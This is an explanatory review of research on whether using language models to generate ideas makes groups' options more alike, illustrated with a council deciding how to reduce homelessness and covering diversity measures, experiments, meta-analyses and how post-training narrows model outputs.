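# Does AI-assisted ideation narrow the options considered in value-laden decisions?

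## What is an option space, and how can one tell that it has narrowed?

AI-assisted ideation is the use of an AI system, usually a language model such as ChatGPT or Claude, to produce ideas or options before anyone judges them. In experiments on creative tasks, mostly things like writing stories and coming up with product ideas, people who took suggestions from a model often did better work individually, but the group's work became more similar. Ethics and public policy differ from these tasks because the options involve values.

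An option is a course of action that someone could choose, and the option space is all the distinct options that the people or bodies facing a decision collectively consider. A hypothetical city council responding to homelessness might consider more shelter beds, rent subsidies, permanent flats without conditions, and a ban on camping in parks. This option space is much smaller than the set of things the city could do. For example, changing the zoning rules so that landlords can let single rooms cheaply may be legal and affordable, but it is outside the option space if nobody proposes it. An option space can therefore narrow even if every course of action remains possible.

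A value-laden decision is one in which people disagree about what matters, so facts alone do not settle which option is best. The council can find out what a shelter bed costs and how many tenants keep a subsidised flat for a year, but it cannot determine from such facts how to weigh the safety of people who sleep outside against their freedom to refuse a shelter, or either of these against the neighbours' use of a park. People who weigh these things differently tend to propose different policies, so leaving out an option can also leave out a value that some people hold.

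### Where options come from

People facing a decision usually look for options first and only then ask what they want from them. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney, in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, calls this habit alternative-focused thinking. He argues instead for value-focused thinking, in which people first spell out their values, which he defines as "principles for evaluating the desirability of any possible alternatives or consequences", and then create options that serve them. In one of his examples, people who draft air pollution standards have usually thought in parts per million of each pollutant, whereas the people affected would also bring up health, visibility and jobs. Gregory and Keeney (1994), in *Creating Policy Alternatives Using Stakeholder Values*, turned the idea into a procedure for public controversies that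 starts with the stakeholders' objectives and builds policy options from them. A workshop in Sabah, Malaysia, used this procedure as the basis for negotiations.

This advice requires people to say what they want, which they are rather bad at. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked MBA students to list every objective relevant to choosing a business school, then showed them a master list of 28. On average, the 62 students who completed the task correctly ticked 13.6 objectives, 7.6 of which they had not thought of themselves. Seventy-one percent had overlooked at least one of the five objectives they later ranked highest. Time to reflect made little difference. Students who were choosing a summer internship at the time, and had a week to think about it, still missed 7.9 of the 14.8 objectives they later called important.

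The ratings suggest that the internship students were not ticking objectives simply because they were given a long list. On a nine-point scale, they rated the importance of the objectives they had missed at 6.8 on average, compared with 7.4 for those they had listed and only 2.9 for a bogus objective that the researchers had added. Bond and colleagues offer no direct evidence on whether missing objectives led to worse choices.

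People also overlook options in much the same way. Siebert and Keeney (2015), in *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives*, found that people facing important personal decisions identified less than half of their alternatives, and that the ones they missed were on average just as good. People who used their objectives as prompts produced more and better options. So a person's unaided range of options, the baseline for judging AI assistance, is already narrow, and outside help has room to widen it.

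Not every prompt helps people think of more objectives. *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) reports that MBA students who saw four sample objectives before they began left out 10.8 relevant objectives on average, compared with 7.9 for students who began with a blank page. All four samples concerned the school's reputation or quality, and the researchers suspect that they anchored students on those topics.

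A group can cover much of what each member misses. In 1995 Keeney began work with Seagate Software, a new company assembled from about a dozen acquired firms, and interviewed 12 of its executives about its objectives for roughly an hour each. He then sent every executive a written list to correct and extend. The combined list had 39 specific objectives, and the managers accepted it as an account of what the company wanted. The average executive had named 14 of them, or 36 percent, and individual totals ranged from 8 to 23. If all 12 had submitted the longest of those lists, eleven of them would have named more objectives than they did, but the group's total would have fallen from 39 to 23.

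### What the model contributes

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Suppose a council officer asks for five ways to reduce street homelessness. The model computes a probability for every token that could follow the request, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the list is complete. Each suggestion therefore depends on the prompt and on the suggestions above it. A setting called temperature changes how often the model draws less likely tokens. Near zero, it almost always draws the most likely one. Higher values make less likely tokens more common, but *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) found that values above 1 often made the output unstable.

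A colleague who types the same request gets another answer sampled from the same probabilities. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, consider it natural for themes and phrasings to recur across such answers unless someone deliberately varies the process. Their point concerns the model's output alone, which is separate from what the officers write down after reading its suggestions and from the policy the council finally adopts.

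### Three quantities and a worked example

Someone who worries that a model has narrowed the council's thinking could mean any of three quantities:

- how many options one person considers;
- how different that person's options are from one another (an officer who lists a winter shelter, a family shelter and a larger shelter has three options and little spread);
- how many distinct options the whole group considers, which is the size of the option space.

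Many studies report collective diversity, which is closely related to the group's count and measures how much ideas differ between people in a group. A fall in collective diversity is called homogenization.

The number of options each person considers and the number of distinct options across the group can move in opposite directions. Suppose ten people list three options each, leaving 20 distinct options after removing duplicates. Now suppose the same ten people consult a model whose suggestions all come from one list of six, and each person writes down four options from that list and one of their own. Each person now has five options instead of three. Even if the ten personal options all differ from each other and from the model's six, the group has only 16 distinct options, so its option space has shrunk by at least a fifth.

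Any two people in the aided group also share at least two options, because each person chose four from the same list of six. In the unaided group, if ten of the 20 options came up twice and ten came up once, the 45 pairs of people would have ten shared options among them, or about one for every four or five pairs.

A group of *n* people (two or more) can reach at most 6 + *n* distinct options with the model and 3*n* without it. The model raises the maximum from six to eight for two people, leaves it at nine for three, and lowers it for four or more. An experiment with pairs might therefore find that the model widens the range of options, while an experiment with a whole council might find that it narrows the range, even though everyone used the same model in the same way.

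The option space in this example also shrinks because people replace their own options with the model's suggestions. If each person had kept all three original options and added four from the model, the group would have ended with at least 20 options and perhaps 26.

### Counts, distances and human coding

The most direct measure is a count of distinct options. For objectives, Bond and colleagues recommend having each person make a list alone, then pooling the lists, removing duplicates and merging similar items under common terms. This procedure works equally well for options. Merging is the difficult step, because "permanent flats without conditions" and "permanent flats with a visiting caseworker" could be one option or two, and a coarse rule might reduce the example's 20 options to 12. Counts also grow with the number of people and the length of their lists, so a fair comparison holds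 these constant or reports them.

Researchers often avoid the merging problem by measuring distance instead. An embedding is a list of numbers, commonly several hundred, that a program computes from a text so that texts close in meaning receive similar lists. Terwiesch and colleagues illustrate this with three product ideas for students. An adjustable book holder and a laptop riser lie near each other, while a strap that fastens a water bottle to a backpack lies far from both. Embedding similarity is a score of how close two texts are on this basis, usually the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. The diversity of a set of *n* options is then one minus the average over all pairs:

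$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j), \qquad \cos(e_i,e_j)=\frac{e_i\cdot e_j}{\|e_i\|\,\|e_j\|}$$

Here *e*ᵢ is the embedding of option *i*. The numerator multiplies two embeddings entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator removes the effect of their lengths. Identical texts have a cosine of 1, and unrelated texts usually come out near 0. Terwiesch and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.221 among 200 product ideas from MBA students and 0.414 among 100 ideas that GPT-4 produced alone, which gives diversity scores of about 0.78 and 0.59. To check whether the students' more varied prose had caused the gap, the researchers had a model rephrase every idea and found that 80% of the gap remained.

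However, two sets of options can have the same *D* even if they are grouped differently. Suppose five of ten people propose more shelter beds and the other five propose rent subsidies, with identical wording within each camp and a cosine similarity of 0 between the camps. Twenty of the 45 pairs match perfectly, so the average similarity is 0.44 and *D* is 0.56. Ten separate options, each with a similarity of 0.44 to every other, have the same *D*. The minimum spanning tree measure distinguishes the two cases. It links all the options by the shortest possible network and takes the average length of a link, which is 0.11 for the two camps and 0.56 for the ten separate options. Another common measure compares each option with the average embedding of the rest. Terwiesch and colleagues used all three, reasoning that any single measure has limitations.

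The choice of measure can greatly change the size of a result. Azad and Baten collected unusual uses for everyday objects, such as a shoe or a key, from three models and divided the diversity of each model's answers by that of answers from 109 people. A ratio of 1 means that the model's answers vary as much as the people's. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ratio was 0.309 by embedding similarity. It was 0.715 when the researchers instead grouped answers that rephrased the same use and measured how often two answers fell in the same group. Both measures show less diversity than in the people's answers, but the embedding result alone would suggest a much greater loss of concepts. The human baseline also matters, because people given the same task repeat each other too, and without the comparison one could attribute to a model overlap that the task itself produces.

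In human coding, people read the options and sort them by a scheme. Coders can record differences that no distance measure captures, such as who bears the burden of a policy or which value it serves. The work is slow, and by choosing the categories, the researcher decides in advance which differences count. Coders can also be too generous. When the students in the 2008 experiments matched their own objectives to the master list, one paired a wish for multicultural and multidisciplinary co-workers with "provides opportunities to interact with senior managers". Bond and colleagues think such matches made the students' lists look more complete than they were.

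### Close in wording, opposed in value

For value-laden decisions, embedding similarity can also mislead because common embedding models tend to score statements by topic and wording. "Clear the camps before opening more housing" and "Open more housing before clearing the camps" use almost the same words but set opposite priorities. "Nobody should have to get sober to get a flat" and "Housing must come without conditions" express much the same view in almost entirely different words. *Measuring Belief Dynamics on Twitter* (2022) reports a cosine similarity of 0.9 between "climate change is real" and "climate change is not real".

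Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, tested this systematically. They had GPT-4o rewrite statements from participants in online deliberations in two ways. One version kept the vocabulary but reversed the stance, and the other kept the opinion but changed the wording. In one statement, a participant argued that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics. The reversed version scored 0.87 for similarity to the original, and the faithful rewording scored 0.82. Across 875 such sets, the best of four widely used embedding models placed the faithful version closer only 48.3 percent of the time, and another did so 6.3 percent of the time. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, found the same problem when they instructed models to retrieve arguments for or against a claim. On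 one dataset, 39.7 percent of the strongest untuned model's results were on the right topic but the wrong side. Extra training on stance cut that to 2 percent, so the problem comes from what developers train these models to do, not from embeddings as such.

Ordinary embeddings still carry some information about values. When Blair and colleagues sorted statements by their closeness to what a participant had written, approval was 15 to 20 percentage points higher in the nearest fifth than in the farthest. They attribute most of this difference to the correlation between stance and wording, since people who share a stance often use similar words. That correlation may well weaken once a model drafts or polishes everyone's text. Ten councillors could then express ten different positions in similar prose, and *D* would fall although no position had disappeared. *D* could also stay high when varied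 prose expresses a single position. A change in *D* is therefore a reason to read the options and code them by stance, which is the only way to establish that a position has disappeared.

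## Do AI suggestions make individuals more creative and groups more alike?

Well before ChatGPT, researchers suspected that writing tools make people's texts more alike. *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024) traces the evidence to 2020, when Arnold and colleagues found that single-word suggestions on smartphone keyboards led people to write more predictably. In 2023, Padmakumar and He had people write short argumentative essays with help from either GPT-3 or InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 further trained to follow instructions. The essays written with InstructGPT resembled each other more in both wording and content, but those written with GPT-3 did not.

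In those experiments, the tool could supply wording as well as ideas. In the next one, people got only an idea and did the writing themselves, which is closer to what happens when a council officer asks a chatbot for suggestions.

### Stories that start from an AI idea

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, recruited 293 people in the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for studies. Each person wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. Doshi and Hauser randomly assigned the writers to three groups. Ninety-five wrote alone, 100 could request one story idea from GPT-4, and 98 could request up to five. Each idea was a three-sentence summary that GPT-4 produced from a fixed prompt, and writers could not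 paste the idea into their story. Nearly nine in ten of those who could request an idea did so.

Another 600 people then rated six stories each on nine-point scales, without yet knowing which writers had access to AI. The novelty score averaged their ratings of how novel, original and rare a story was. The usefulness score averaged their ratings of how well the story suited its audience, how feasible it would be to turn it into a book, and how likely a publisher would be to take it.

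| Change compared with writers working alone | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty, all writers | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness, all writers | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Novelty, less creative writers | +6.3% | +10.7% |
| Usefulness, less creative writers | +5.5% | +11.5% |
| Similarity to the other stories, as a share of the range among unaided stories | +10.7% | +8.9% |

The largest gains for all writers were about 0.3 points for novelty and 0.45 for usefulness on the nine-point scale. To find out who gained most, Doshi and Hauser had everyone first complete the divergent association task, in which people list ten words as unrelated to each other as possible and are scored on how far apart the words' embeddings lie. Low scorers with access to five AI ideas also got ratings up to 26.6 percent higher for how well written their stories were, which put them level with the high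 scorers. Readers already liked the high scorers' stories, and those ratings hardly changed. Doshi and Hauser found no evidence that the AI ideas improved the best stories. The writers seem not to have noticed a benefit, since their ratings of their own stories did not differ between the conditions.

The percentages in the last row of the table show each increase in similarity as a share of the range of scores among unaided stories. They do not mean that the stories became a tenth more alike. Doshi and Hauser compared the embedding of each story with the average embedding of all the others in its condition and multiplied the cosine by 100. Access to one AI idea raised this score by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. The lowest and highest scores among the unaided stories were only 8.1 points apart because all the stories had the same length and one of three topics. Even the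 unaided stories averaged about 83 out of 100 in similarity to an AI idea that their writers had never seen.

A story can be rated more novel while the whole set becomes more uniform because the two measures involve different comparisons. Each reader saw six stories, two on each topic. AI-aided stories were more likely to have a plot twist, but a reader could not tell how many other writers had received a similar one. The similarity score is based on every story in the condition. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by asking for an idea but readers as a whole get a narrower range of stories.

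The researchers also acknowledge limits in the study's design. Eight sentences gave writers little room to move away from the starting idea, so the effect could be weaker in longer work. The writers could not talk to the model, and none had been chosen for talent or experience.

### Several ideas from each person

Doshi and Hauser collected only one story per writer, so they could not check whether each person's own range of ideas had shrunk. Anderson and colleagues were able to check this because their participants wrote lists of ideas. They recruited 36 people and excluded three who had not followed the instructions. Each person did two tasks with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and two with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards that offers creative prompts such as "Turn it upside down". The tasks included making a stuffed toy more fun to play with and imagining what would happen if gravity suddenly became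 very weak. Participants had eight minutes per task and were asked to produce as many ideas as possible, preferably ones that nobody else would think of.

ChatGPT slightly widened the range of ideas each person produced. The average person listed 8.4 ideas with ChatGPT and 7.3 with the cards. Coders who did not know which tool each person had used sorted the ideas into categories, and the lists covered an average of 8.6 categories with ChatGPT and 6.8 with the cards. The ideas on each person's list were about equally spread out, with an average distance from the centre of that person's ideas of 0.65 with ChatGPT and 0.66 with the cards.

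Different people's ideas were more alike with ChatGPT than with the cards, even though each person had more ideas and just as much variety. The average distance between an idea and the centre of everyone's ideas was 0.28 with the cards and 0.24 with ChatGPT. A difference this large would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time if the tools had the same effect.

It is less clear whether the group also had fewer distinct ideas. Anderson and colleagues counted the ideas that no other participant had produced and found an average of 0.74 per person with ChatGPT and 0.97 with the cards. With only 33 people, that gap could be due to chance (*p* = 0.108). Two other ways of scoring rare ideas also showed no clear difference. These counts come closer to measuring the number of options than distances between embeddings do, so the study is better evidence that ideas became more similar than that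 options were lost.

Part of the gap could also come from the cards, since a card that tells people to turn things upside down may itself push them in unusual directions. About two-thirds of the participants wrote down some ideas of their own before they consulted ChatGPT, and only one copied an entire answer without editing it. But they felt less responsible for the ChatGPT ideas, crediting themselves with 48 percent of the responsibility, compared with 64 percent for the ideas they had with the cards.

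### Nine toys with the same name

The most striking case of overlap comes from data that Lee and Chung (2024) collected to study individual creativity. They had adults solve small creative problems with ChatGPT, with a web search or with no help. *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"*, an attempt by Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues to reproduce the calculations, describes six randomized experiments with GPT-3.5 in which raters found the ChatGPT-assisted answers more creative by about a third of a standard deviation to almost two.

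Each participant in those experiments submitted one idea, such as a gift, a toy made from everyday objects or a new use for a household item. In *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) reanalysed data from five experiments to compare ideas across participants. One task asked for a toy that used a brick and a fan. According to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, a summary from the authors' own research centre, 94 percent of the ideas from people with ChatGPT shared concepts with other ideas, and nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Every idea in the human-only group was unique.

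A person who may submit only one idea has to give up their own to use ChatGPT's. This kind of replacement shrank the option space in the earlier example of ten people. The 94 percent figure does not measure how many different toys are in the pool. If 47 of 50 ideas overlap with at least one other, those 47 could be versions of two toys or of more than twenty.

In the reanalysis, a loss of diversity was common across Lee and Chung's tasks, but only the task with the brick and the fan showed near-total overlap. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that ideas from the ChatGPT groups were significantly less diverse in 37 of 45 comparisons, and that one experiment showed no clear drop. Meincke and his co-authors suspect that its task was so narrow that people's ideas had little room to differ even without ChatGPT. The 45 comparisons are not independent, because they come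 from only five experiments and must reuse the same ideas with different measures or comparison groups. The count of significant results also does not measure how large the drops were.

Later work extends the pattern to other kinds of ideas. *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, by Doshi, Hauser and two colleagues in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reviews four studies that members of the team had worked on. Besides the short stories, these covered humorous captions, stories that people wrote together with a model, and proposals for reusing waste. In every study, ideas produced with AI help were more similar to one another. In the caption experiment, however, similarity did not increase when people used AI only to choose among captions they had thought of themselves.

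The waste study comes closest to a policy problem. Evaluators preferred the AI-assisted proposals for overall quality and for financial and environmental value, but rated the human crowd's proposals as more novel. One of the crowd's proposals used foundry dust and waste plastic to make interlocking bricks. However, the study compared a crowd working without AI to a single person working with it, so it is evidence about replacing a crowd with one person and a model, not about giving everyone in the crowd a model.

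### Two averages that look far apart

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into an average. Because the studies use different scales, researchers first divide the difference between the two groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{aided}} - \bar{x}_{\text{unaided}}}{s}$$

The result is Cohen's *d*. Hedges' *g* is the same quantity with a small correction for studies with few participants.

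*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) reports an average effect of *g* = −0.863 on the diversity of ideas. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) draws on a larger body of studies and describes the effect as small. The conference paper on that analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports *d* = 0.334. The signs differ only because Holzner and colleagues measured a fall in diversity, while de Rooij and Biskjaer measured a rise in similarity.

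| | Holzner and colleagues | de Rooij and Biskjaer |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect | *g* = −0.863 (diversity) | *d* = 0.334 (similarity) |
| Evidence | 6 observations from 4 studies with 1,017 people | 61 effect sizes from 19 studies |
| Period | search ended in May 2025 | studies published from 2022 to early 2026 |
| Tasks | stories, research proposals, business ideas | divergent thinking, idea generation, writing, visual art |

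Much of the gap probably arises because the first average rests on so little evidence. Its six observations vary widely, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −1.328 to −0.398. When Holzner and colleagues left out one outlier, the average shrank to −0.656. Two of the six observations come from Doshi and Hauser's experiment, presumably one for each AI condition, which would mean that both rely on the same 95 unaided writers. Another comes from a study that compared short stories by 59 people and 60 language models. The models in that study seem to have written alone, so it does not belong in an average for people who write with a model's help.

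The second average also covers more kinds of tasks, including very open ones where AI help made less difference. De Rooij and Biskjaer used a three-level statistical model, which takes into account that results from the same study are usually related. Without that adjustment, a study that reports ten measures could count almost as much as ten studies.

Such numbers can also differ for a technical reason, even if the underlying change in people's ideas is the same. If researchers average a person's similarity score over ten ideas, some of the randomness cancels out, and the scores vary less from person to person than with one idea each. The standard deviation in the formula gets smaller, so *d* gets larger. An experiment with long lists can therefore report a bigger effect than one with single ideas. 0.334 seems the better general estimate, though the results behind the larger figure show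 that the effect can be much stronger in particular experiments.

Few people reading a handful of proposals would notice an increase in similarity of a third of a standard deviation. If similarity scores follow bell curves with the same spread in both groups, about 63 percent of the AI-aided texts would be more similar to the rest of their group than the median unaided text is to its own, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. If someone picked one text at random from each group, the AI-aided text would have the higher score about 59 percent of the time. For an effect of 0.863 standard deviations, these figures are 81 and 73 percent.

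The number of options a group loses depends on the group's size as well as the effect size, so a *d* of 0.334 does not mean that a third of the options disappear. As in the earlier example, the loss can grow as more people join, even if the average similarity between two people's ideas stays the same. De Rooij and Biskjaer similarly call the effect subtle in isolated cases but consequential when many people use similar systems.

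Holzner and colleagues also pooled the evidence on individual creativity. Across 21 observations with 2,798 people, those with AI help did better by *g* = 0.273 (confidence interval 0.018 to 0.528). The interval only just excludes zero, and includes it when certain studies are left out. Laypeople gained considerably more (0.654), while the averages for participants with academic and business backgrounds were close to zero. This is broadly consistent with Doshi and Hauser's finding that AI ideas helped weaker writers and did little for stronger ones. So giving a model to experienced staff could narrow an organisation's range of ideas without improving the individual ideas much.

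### Defined problems, real essays and the weeks afterwards

De Rooij and Biskjaer sorted the experiments into four types of task: idea generation, divergent thinking, writing and visual art. They found the strongest effect in idea generation and no strong evidence of differences among the other three. An idea generation task sets a specific problem, such as how to improve public transport (Dolan, 2026, *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*), whereas a divergent thinking task might ask for creative uses for a paperclip.

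This matters for value-laden decisions because they usually begin with a defined problem. A council that asks how to reduce street homelessness has a task much more like the transport task than the paperclip task. The result does not show what would happen in the council, since de Rooij and Biskjaer did not sort the studies by whether people disagreed about what mattered. But it gives no reason to expect practical constraints to keep a group from converging.

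Meincke and his co-authors attribute the lack of a clear drop in diversity in one experiment in Lee and Chung's data to a narrow task. That explanation and the one above could both be right, though they may seem to conflict. People who face a very tight constraint may give similar answers with or without a model, which leaves little diversity to lose. A problem such as public transport steers people towards practical solutions but still leaves them many ways to differ.

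Outside the laboratory, de Rooij and Biskjaer found a small but statistically significant loss of diversity, based on relatively few studies of essays and artworks published before and after AI tools became common. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues examined a much larger body of writing, comparing personal statements by 372,793 US college applicants from before and after language models came into wide use. The later statements used more varied wording but expressed more similar ideas, even though applicants have a strong reason to stand out.

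If that pattern holds more generally, a committee reading AI-assisted proposals could mistake varied phrasing for varied views. But the admissions study cannot show how much of the change came from AI. It compares essays across years without identifying which applicants used a model, and the applicants and essay questions may have changed too.

It is also unclear whether people's ideas stay more alike after they stop using the model. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (*When ChatGPT is gone*, 2024) followed 61 university students. On day 1, everyone completed two creative tasks without help. For the next five days, 31 of them used ChatGPT with GPT-4 for a new pair of tasks each day, while the other 30 continued alone. On day 7, and again in a follow-up survey on day 30, everyone worked without ChatGPT.

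The students produced more novel and more useful ideas than the control group while they had ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues conclude that this advantage disappeared once the students lost access, although their tables still show a couple of small differences, including one in novelty on day 30. The similarity among the students' ideas lasted longer. On the first day, average similarity was 0.35 among the future ChatGPT users and 0.36 in the control group. On day 30, when both groups listed uses for a sponge, it was 0.39 among the former ChatGPT users and 0.33 in the control group.

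That combination is worrying because it would leave people with the drawback of AI assistance after they had lost the benefit. But the day-30 result rests on one short task and 61 people from a single university. The significance test may also exaggerate the evidence if it treated pairs of people as separate observations, since 31 people form 465 pairs and each person's answers affect 30 of them. De Rooij and Biskjaer pooled the few studies that gave people new tasks after they had worked with AI, and also found signs of a lasting effect, which they call preliminary.

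### Would newer models change the result?

Most of the experiments above used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which are now several generations old. One could reasonably object that better models will offer better and more varied ideas, and there was some early support for this. Axios' *Study* (2025), a news report on research by Meincke and his colleagues, says that GPT-4's ideas were more diverse than GPT-3.5's but still far less diverse than people's.

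Models from different companies have come to give more similar answers over time. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) gave the same prompts to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. One set of prompts asked for unusual uses of everyday objects, and the other consisted of 100 open-ended requests from real users. They measured the distance between the answers of models that different companies had released at around the same time. From the earliest models to the latest, the average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 for unusual uses, and from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 for the real requests. Because some companies release many more models than others, Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per company in each period, and the distance declined every time.

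They call the analysis preliminary, and the larger decline deserves some caution. They turned each model's full list of uses into a single embedding, so newer models could have become more alike partly in the length or layout of their lists. They also collected only one answer per prompt from each model, so the trend shows how much different models resemble each other, not whether any one model repeats itself more than before. Azad and Baten tested variety within a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and still found less than among people, although the size of the gap depended heavily on the measure.

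More elaborate prompting does not seem to stop different models from giving similar ideas either. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports that certain briefs, keywords and prompting strategies made individual ideas more novel, but different models still gave similar answers, with a heavy bias towards digital technology. A council looking for ways to reduce homelessness could therefore get many suggestions for apps and few for changes to zoning rules.

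These newer results come from models working alone. People using a model can reject suggestions, ask follow-up questions and combine the answers with what they already know, and newer models may be better at such exchanges. The effect on people who use current models could therefore be smaller than 0.334, or larger if they accept more suggestions because the suggestions are better.

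## Why do people who consult the same model end up with similar ideas?

Two council officers who separately ask a model how to reduce homelessness can end up with similar lists. The model produces a few answers far more often than the rest, and people tend to stay close to examples they have seen. Someone who uses the model also saves time, while any harm from the group's loss of variety falls mostly on others. Experiments support the explanations about models and examples, though they mostly test one step at a time. The explanation about incentives relies more on theory.

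### How training concentrates a model's answers

A base model is one that has only learned to predict text. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) point out in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* that predicting the next token favours likely continuations over rare ones. If texts about homelessness mention shelter beds much more often than zoning, a base model will suggest shelter beds more often too. That alone need not make its suggestions less varied than people's, because people also repeat common ideas.

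Developers then post-train the base model on sample answers and on human or automated judgments of its own answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that human judgments favour familiar text. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct and used a base model to find the more probable answer in each pair. Raters tended to find that answer more helpful, and a second base model gave a similar result. However, the pairs were matched only on correctness, so raters may have partly preferred clearer writing, which could also be more probable.

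To work out what this preference does to a model, Zhang and colleagues treat a rater's score as the answer's true quality plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model. Post-training looks for answers with high scores but applies a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the base model. The best solution is

$$p_{\text{new}}(y)\;\propto\;p_{\text{base}}(y)^{\gamma}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{q(y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad \gamma = 1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

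where *y* is an answer and *q*(*y*) is its true quality. If raters prefer typical text at all, α is above zero and γ is above 1. Among equally good answers, the quality term makes no difference. Training then simply raises each probability to the power γ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

The following table applies this to five options for the council. The starting probabilities and the values of γ are invented.

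| Option | Base model | Sharpened, γ = 2 | Sharpened, γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More shelter beds | 40% | 58.2% | 82.0% |
| Rent subsidies | 25% | 22.7% | 12.5% |
| Permanent flats without conditions | 20% | 14.5% | 5.1% |
| Ban on camping in parks | 10% | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| Zoning change for single rooms | 5% | 0.9% | 0.02% |
| Average number of distinct options if ten people get one suggestion each | 3.9 | 3.1 | 2.2 |

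The raters in this example think all five options are equally good. Even so, the chance that at least one of the ten people hears about the zoning change falls from 40 percent to 9 percent when γ is 2, and to 0.2 percent when γ is 4.

Post-training can also exaggerate a majority opinion even when raters don't prefer familiar text. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* attributes this to the usual form of the penalty for diverging from the base model. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer an answer that puts shelters first, 40 percent prefer one that puts permanent flats first, and the base model gives both the same probability. The standard method for turning such votes into scores puts the shelter answer ahead by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. If the penalty's weight, β, is 0.1, the trained model would favor the shelter answer by 58 to 1, choosing it about 98 percent of the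 time. If β is 1, the model would match the raters' split.

### Base models and post-trained models compared

These formulas describe an idealised training process. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured diversity in a real one. The study used Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training, and collected 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks. The embedding-based diversity score was 0.32 for the base model, 0.12 for the finished version that reasons step by step before answering, and 0.11 for the finished version that answers directly.

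On story prompts, the reasoning version's score for varied vocabulary rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Another model, used as a judge, rated its stories better than the base model's in more than 97 percent of comparisons.

Raters' preference for familiar text cannot explain all of this loss. The reasoning version lost 62 percent of the base model's diversity in the first stage of post-training, when it was learning to imitate answers from two other models, before any training on preference judgments. The direct version lost 38 percent in its imitation stage and another 23 percentage points in preference training. Some of the preference judgments came from a GPT model, so this second drop is not direct evidence about human taste. Versions trained only on rewards, without either stage, kept 93 percent of the diversity on average but were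 much less accurate at mathematics.

The sample answers used in post-training can have very specific effects. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced a recurring story pattern, with a character called Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. The stage at which variety disappears differs between model families. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the texts they should match. So post-training often, but not always, narrows a model's answers.

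Some of the lost diversity came from removing wrong answers, which accounted for more than 90 percent of the loss in one set of programming tasks. But in a test of following instructions, 83 percent of the loss remained when Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers. This check can't be done for value-laden questions, because they have no agreed correct answers.

The reasoning version lost 78 percent of the base model's diversity on PRISM, a collection of prompts that includes contested topics. Its answers still often contradicted one another, while the direct version's mostly did not. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions reflected different viewpoints or mere inconsistency, or which viewpoints had disappeared.

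### Asking one model many times

Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, tested how independent separate chats with the same model are by comparing 99 people with 99 sessions of GPT-4o. Each person and each session produced ten ideas for fitness products, one at a time, with the earlier ideas still visible. The researchers had a model sort every idea by fitness goal, psychological need and product type, which allows 810 combinations. A portable dumbbell set for holidays, for example, combines strength, convenience and traditional equipment.

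The people's 990 ideas covered 208 combinations, while GPT-4o's covered 89. The model could have repeated itself within a session, since each idea depends on the text above it, or started separate sessions from the same few ideas.

Within a session, GPT-4o and people both added about 1.02 new categories with each idea, out of a possible three, so both often returned to themes they had already used. But GPT-4o's first ideas were already less varied than people's. In randomly drawn groups of ten, GPT-4o's first ideas covered an average of 8.7 of the 28 categories, compared with 14.3 for people's.

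Deng and colleagues attribute the similarity to shared knowledge. Different people know different things, so a birdwatcher might suggest a hiking app that follows migrating birds, which would not occur to most software engineers. A model learns from text by both, but every session draws on the same pooled knowledge. When the researchers told the model to answer as a different ordinary person in each session, the number of combinations rose to 208, although each session became more repetitive.

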